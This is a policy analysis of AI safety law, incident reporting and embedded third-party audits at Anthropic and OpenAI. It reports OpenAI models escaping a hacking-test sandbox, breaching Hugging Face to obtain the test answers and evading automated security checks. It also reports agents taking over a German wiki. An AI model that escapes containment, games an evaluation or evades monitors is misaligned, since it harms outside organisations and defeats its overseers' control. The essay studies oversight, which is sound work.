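A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company's lawyers a reason to weaken those promises. Suppose one developer promises at least four weeks of external testing and another promises "appropriate testing". Both test a model for two weeks and release it. The first has broken the law, but the second almost certainly has not. After watching the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a cautious developer might replace every number and "must" in its framework with weaker wording.

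*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a similar problem with reporting duties. If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a less rigorous one or none at all.

Some recent changes fit this prediction. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. But promises to pause are the hardest to keep when companies are competing, so competition alone could explain the change, without any effect from SB 53.

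A good reply to the objection is that precise promises in safety frameworks were easy to make before 2026, because a company could break them without breaking this law. If a developer now cuts its promise from four weeks to two and keeps it, the public can rely on that shorter period, whereas the company might not have honored the longer one. The company also has to publish and explain the change, so the public can see that the promise is weaker. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little, since a company may choose and change its own plan as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

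Breaking a promise could cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, about as much as one day's delay in the earlier break-even example. A fine that small gives the developer little reason either to follow its framework or to rewrite it. Bad publicity and the risk of several violations at once probably matter more.

A legal minimum would remove much of the incentive to be vague. If the law required, say, ten working days of outside testing for a model at the "high" level, a company could not avoid that by promising less. But lawmakers would have to choose the number, and a fixed number would delay some releases that need less testing.

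### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test of their hacking ability left the test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to get the test's answers. OpenAI had known of related problems for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which draws on the company's technical report.

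| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models under test reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
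| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has slowed some training |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside groups publish theirs |

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions fit the June alert. Staff saw the alert and made a decision about it, so the monitoring worked up to that point. How bad the decision was depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

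The accounts also differ on who discovered the intrusion. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the unusual activity. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, but someone who read only the first would form a more favourable impression of OpenAI.

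Three days after the disclosure, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI brought in the safety groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently. The full report came 36 days after the first disclosure. A good investigation of such a complex event could well need that long, which is an argument for requiring a short notice immediately and a detailed report later.

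### Why California's reporting rule probably did not apply

Arnold and Llerena explain why the intrusion probably did not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

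Each part of that definition is open to argument:

- **Deception.** The models may have tried to hide what they were doing, or they may simply have used every means available. In July, outsiders could not tell. The August assessment by METR and Redwood found that they had evaded automated security checks, which strengthens the case for deception.
- **The evaluation.** KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
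- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial damage, a long way from the deaths or billion-dollar losses that the law has in mind.

The evidence on deception emerged five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but a developer has 15 days to report. A company would therefore have to decide whether to report before anyone had the facts that determine whether it must. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, since governments want incident reports so they can learn such facts. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they will have the same problem when they take effect in 2027.

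Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that his work on the subject is not finished. Even a reportable incident would have been reported to a state office, not to the public. Hugging Face's users learned of the break-in because both companies chose to announce it.

### What OpenAI reported in Europe

OpenAI and Anthropic first told the European Commission about their incidents informally. Foo (2026) reports that officials said in July that they would consider whether to follow up more formally. The AI Office sent formal requests for information after it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

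Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably did not, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI named two models and described only one as unreleased, which could support a duty to report. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, the exemption may not cover its part in the attack, even if that part was smaller.

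Küsters considers the gap structural, because developers by definition run their most demanding tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the duty to report is in practice. OpenAI filed a formal report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over, but the Commission would not tell Reuters, cited by The Next Web, when the report arrived. The takeover happened in the spring and OpenAI did not confirm it publicly until 5 September, so the date would show whether OpenAI had reported "without undue delay", as the law requires. The Commission told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that it was in contact with OpenAI about the other incident, known as RubyGems, but had received no formal report. The AI Act does not state clearly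 how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI could not report an incident it had not noticed.

### The letter from 15 states

The attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve documents on 11 subjects, including earlier intrusions and any staff warnings about test safety, and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

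None of the three states with laws for frontier developers signed the letter. The signatories relied on older, general laws, which apply whether or not a model is on sale, so a developer can face an investigation over a model that no AI law yet covers. But general laws give developers little guidance on what to record or when to report, so developers learn what the officials want only after something has gone wrong.

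The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. This demand could conflict with European rules, because OpenAI has signed the EU Code and would struggle to complete the Code's assessment of cyberattack risk without such tests. A complete halt could have delayed releases or left the company with less evidence about that risk. OpenAI said it moved the tests into more secure environments and resumed some, while many others stayed on hold.

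### OpenAI's request and its slower training

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development. This description of conduct closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would probably not cover an incident like the wiki takeover, in which nobody lost confidential information.

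OpenAI fought California's first AI safety bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, so some critics suspect its motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the changes could become a "moat", protecting established companies by raising costs for smaller rivals, but that the protections might still be necessary.

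A revenue threshold like the one SB 53 already uses would exempt start-ups. Kimura's concern becomes serious if the state later extends the new duties to smaller firms, because monitoring costs much more than paperwork. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a developer that spends $50 million a year on such computing would pay $10 million for monitoring, nearly 20 times the highest estimate for a year of RAISE Act paperwork.

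According to the same post, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. The company wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Customers could use its existing products throughout.

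OpenAI spent most of this slowdown securing and monitoring the places where it trains and tests its models. Neither a transparency law nor report writing caused the delay. OpenAI had also found signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework, so the two-week delay cannot be attributed to the intrusion alone. Still, pausing one evaluation in June would almost certainly have disrupted work less than pausing much of the research programme in August.

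OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under that rule, an alert like the one in June might have stopped the evaluation. The rule will also stop some harmless evaluations, and the research time lost will depend on the false alarm rate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that voluntary pauses would spread, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. OpenAI's pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down alone. But the pause was short and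 partial and followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do under stronger competitive pressure.

### What a single case can establish

A single case can disprove a general claim. The April 2025 case showed that an update can be flawed despite good test scores and satisfied trial users, and the July 2026 case that a model can harm outsiders before its release, contrary to the assumption behind duties that begin at launch. Detailed accounts also show where in a process a warning was lost, which surveys and indexes seldom do.

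Case reports like these can't establish a rate, however many there are, because people select them by outcome. Suppose OpenAI's testers have vague doubts about 40 updates over several years, and four of those updates turn out to be faulty. Holding all 40 for three days each would add up to 120 days of delay to stop four bad releases. That may be worth it, but the public reads a detailed account of one of the four and hears nothing about the 36 false alarms, so waiting looks like the obvious choice.

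The choice of company is similarly misleading. All three cases involve OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users and published much of the evidence against itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes from test environments soon after OpenAI did. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice the ones it had, or kept quiet about them. KQED found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often developers keep quiet.

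Case reports also cannot show what would have happened under a different rule. A test for flattery might have caught the fault in GPT-4o, or OpenAI might have set the passing score too low to catch it. Developers could make such questions easier to answer by recording every doubt a tester raises and every serious alert, what they decided in response, and what happened next. An outside auditor could then compare the warnings that proved right with those that did not, and calculate how many days of delay preventing each fault would have required.

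## Trials of audits that run alongside development

An auditor who works inside an AI developer's company can read a tester's doubts or a monitoring alert in the week they arise and test a model while engineers are still training it. Most of this work can proceed without delaying a release. Brundage and colleagues published a detailed design for such audits in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed, on different terms, to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

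### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want more than publication for reasons besides confidentiality. Published test results rarely include the exact test conditions, so readers cannot judge whether the results would hold in ordinary use. Readers also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Under the proposed design, auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of management decisions.

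The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. That scope would have covered the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The auditors would also examine social effects such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, so they could investigate a chatbot that flatters its users, which an audit limited to catastrophic risk would not cover.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

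| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | More confidential material, fewer company statements and a view of risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
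| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until someone works out how to do an AAL-4 audit, a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed. Higher levels also require more access and probably more time. A developer could reasonably have its minor releases audited at AAL-1 and the whole company audited at AAL-2 on a slower schedule.

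### Conclusions that lapse

To keep audits from going out of date, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every conclusion. A conclusion would lapse automatically if one of its assumptions failed. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the programming interface.

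Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, and in December 2026 an auditor concludes that the assistant gives attackers no significant help. The conclusion holds as long as the model's weights stay the same, the assistant cannot open web pages, and its filter refuses at least 95% of a daily sample of 500 dangerous requests. The next quarter might go like this:

| Week | Event | Auditor's response | Delay |
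|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Engineers change the interface and edit prompts | Software checks the three conditions | None |
| 3 | A new filter refuses only 93% of the sample | The conclusion lapses until engineers restore the old filter | The new filter waits for repairs |
| 6 | A web-browsing tool is ready | Review of cyberattack risk, five working days | One week |
| 8 | No change to the product | Interviews about who approves launches and who answers alerts | None |
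| 12 | A new flagship model is ready | Full assessment of 20 working days, of which the auditor did 15 on earlier versions | One week |

Two releases wait a week each, while about 60 days of ordinary changes go straight to users. If every change needed a 20-day review, each would arrive four weeks late. Like the predetermined change control plans for medical devices, the scheme settles in advance which changes need no new review.

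A lapsed audit conclusion does not by itself stop a release. The company could launch the browsing tool in week 6 without waiting, but its customers would see that no current audit covered it. The consequences would depend on who relies on the audit. An insurer might suspend its cover, or a law might forbid the release.

The limits also need to be set carefully, because chance alone can trigger a lapse. If the filter refuses 98% of dangerous requests, a limit of 97% would produce about four false lapses in a 90-day quarter because of random variation in the daily samples. A limit of 95% would produce almost none, and would still catch a fall to 93% on the first day about 95% of the time. But it would catch a fall to 96% only about one day in ten. This kind of monitoring suits faults that a computer can count, but automated audits have found concealed faults much less reliably.

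### METR at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. A tester who has only the finished model cannot check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

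In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Anthropic supplied the six-member team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can make it remove confidential information.

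METR's first long assessment under these conditions had already begun by then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. That comes to roughly 27 person-weeks on one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, compared with five person-weeks for a team of five with a one-week testing window.

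Anthropic kept releasing models during the long assessment. METR's *Updates* page lists a separate pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about halfway through. A company can therefore launch a product during a deep investigation, at least when the launch does not depend on the findings.

An earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was similarly designed to be repeated at intervals, not at each release. METR assessed companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

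### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Apollo Research, METR and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's models and safeguards behave. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

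| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, starting with AI's effect on research speed | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
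| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules on disclosure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

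Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

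Transluce published the fullest terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks from early December for the assessment. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must approve the staff, and it pays for computing but not for the assessment itself. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report and can also hear complaints about access.

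The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. OpenAI mainly attributed the Hugging Face attack to a research model that had never gone on sale. Under these terms, Transluce could report a similar danger in such a model to the committee but not to the public. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is ordinary practice in computer security, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. The delay also means the public may read about a fault only after the product has launched.

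Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers were similarly disappointed.

Transluce's terms include no power to delay a release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic's assessors have no independent authority either, because Anthropic can revoke whatever it has granted. Assessors can persuade managers, publish later or, at OpenAI, complain to a board committee. These arrangements add little delay because they leave the launch decision entirely with the company.

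### What the assessors have found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first published result of the deeper access. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

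Access to confidential drafts produced a more specific finding, which readers of the public document could not have made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

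METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, 113 days later, which was too late to affect how Anthropic handled those models in July, though it could affect how the company applies the threshold to later ones.

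Assessors have found practical faults during shorter visits. According to METR's list of updates, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Assessors do not need a finished model for this work, so they can do it between launches.

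External review has also led to changes in documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected the company to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

No published finding appears to have changed a release decision. The pilots at OpenAI have barely started, and METR and Anthropic agreed on the main question, concluding that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor thinks a valuable model is unsafe and the company wants to launch it. Assessors may still have influence that the public can't see, such as when engineers fix a fault on the day an assessor mentions it. Companies could reveal this influence by publishing, after a suitable delay, how many faults assessors reported before each launch and how many of those the company fixed.

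### The AI Office's workshops

The EU Code calls for independent outside evaluators in most full assessments, but the AI Office is still deciding who qualifies. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would reflect expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts received the proposal well but raised some concerns, and the Office says its views may change.

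A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as requiring employee-like access over an extended period, so Transluce's pilot would not qualify. The Office is asking how long assessors should stay, on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade the assessors.

None of this binds developers yet. A public list of qualified evaluators could still save time, because developers would not have to check each evaluator's credentials from scratch. If the standard is so strict that few organisations meet it, developers may have to wait for an evaluator.

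### California's AB 1

California's Assembly Bill 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was introduced on 7 December 2026 and would make embedded assessment a legal duty. It would expand SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill also contains rules on emergency shutdown and would establish a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. It treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

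AB 1 would lower the threshold for covered models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses for its strictest model duties. The law would therefore cover more developers, and their number would grow as computing became cheaper. An assessor working inside the company could notice a problem months before an annual auditor like those Illinois will require.

A legal duty would answer part of Gyges' criticism, because a developer could no longer end the arrangement at will. How much AB 1 would slow releases depends on what an assessor has the power to do after finding a problem. If the assessor only reports, the company can launch on schedule and accept the legal risk. If the assessor must approve the launch, every covered release would have to wait for testing of uncertain length.

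The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring the bill, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz expects something similar to pass once its technical problems are fixed. A companion bill, SB 27, would intervene much more directly in the pace of development. It would limit the share of computing that developers spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lawmakers may amend both bills heavily or reject them.

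### Independence from the host

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a government and have legal powers.

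METR has reduced the financial side of this problem. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies provide access and computing. METR is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that it can contradict a company it assesses. A finding that stopped a company's launch would be a stronger test.

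Money could compromise other assessors more easily. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. Its findings may help OpenAI build safer models, but outsiders should not treat them as an independent audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and alternatives to payment by the audited company. These safeguards would do little about friendships in a small field. Rotating individual assessors, an idea on the AI Office's agenda, might help, but each new assessor would need time to learn how the company works.

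### Too few auditors

Few people can judge the training of an advanced model, and the same organisations are repeatedly involved. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and also carries out pre-release evaluations. If a developer needs METR for a launch when METR's staff are busy elsewhere, the developer has to delay the launch or accept a shorter assessment.

The shortage may be manageable for a handful of leading companies. METR's long assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If ten developers each needed four such assessments a year, the work would take about 24 full-time specialists. With 100 developers it would take nearly 250, so a low computing threshold could create long queues.

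Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture can hire faster than a small non-profit, but it also sells AI services to businesses and governments, so its independence will need checking too. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards for access or reporting and no settled funding system.

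### Secrets

Assessors also bring a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's assessors use company equipment in a company workspace, so the company's security controls apply to them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Six carefully screened visitors add little to the risk already posed by the company's many employees. The greater danger may be that know-how passes unintentionally between developers that share an evaluator, a risk Charnock and colleagues describe.

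### Audits that become paperwork

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", as some of New York's hiring audits seem to have done. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. An assessor can test the claim that "our monitoring would detect a model that tried to copy its own weights" by attempting such a copy, but "we take monitoring seriously" is too vague to test.

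Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures, so that companies cannot prepare for a fixed test. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

An oversight body could test assessors with planted faults, as researchers do in auditing games. Developers would occasionally hide a known fault in a model or its records, and the oversight body would publish whether the assessors found it. If they found 12 of 20 over several years, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Even this imprecise estimate would be a better basis than current guesses for deciding how long a release should wait.
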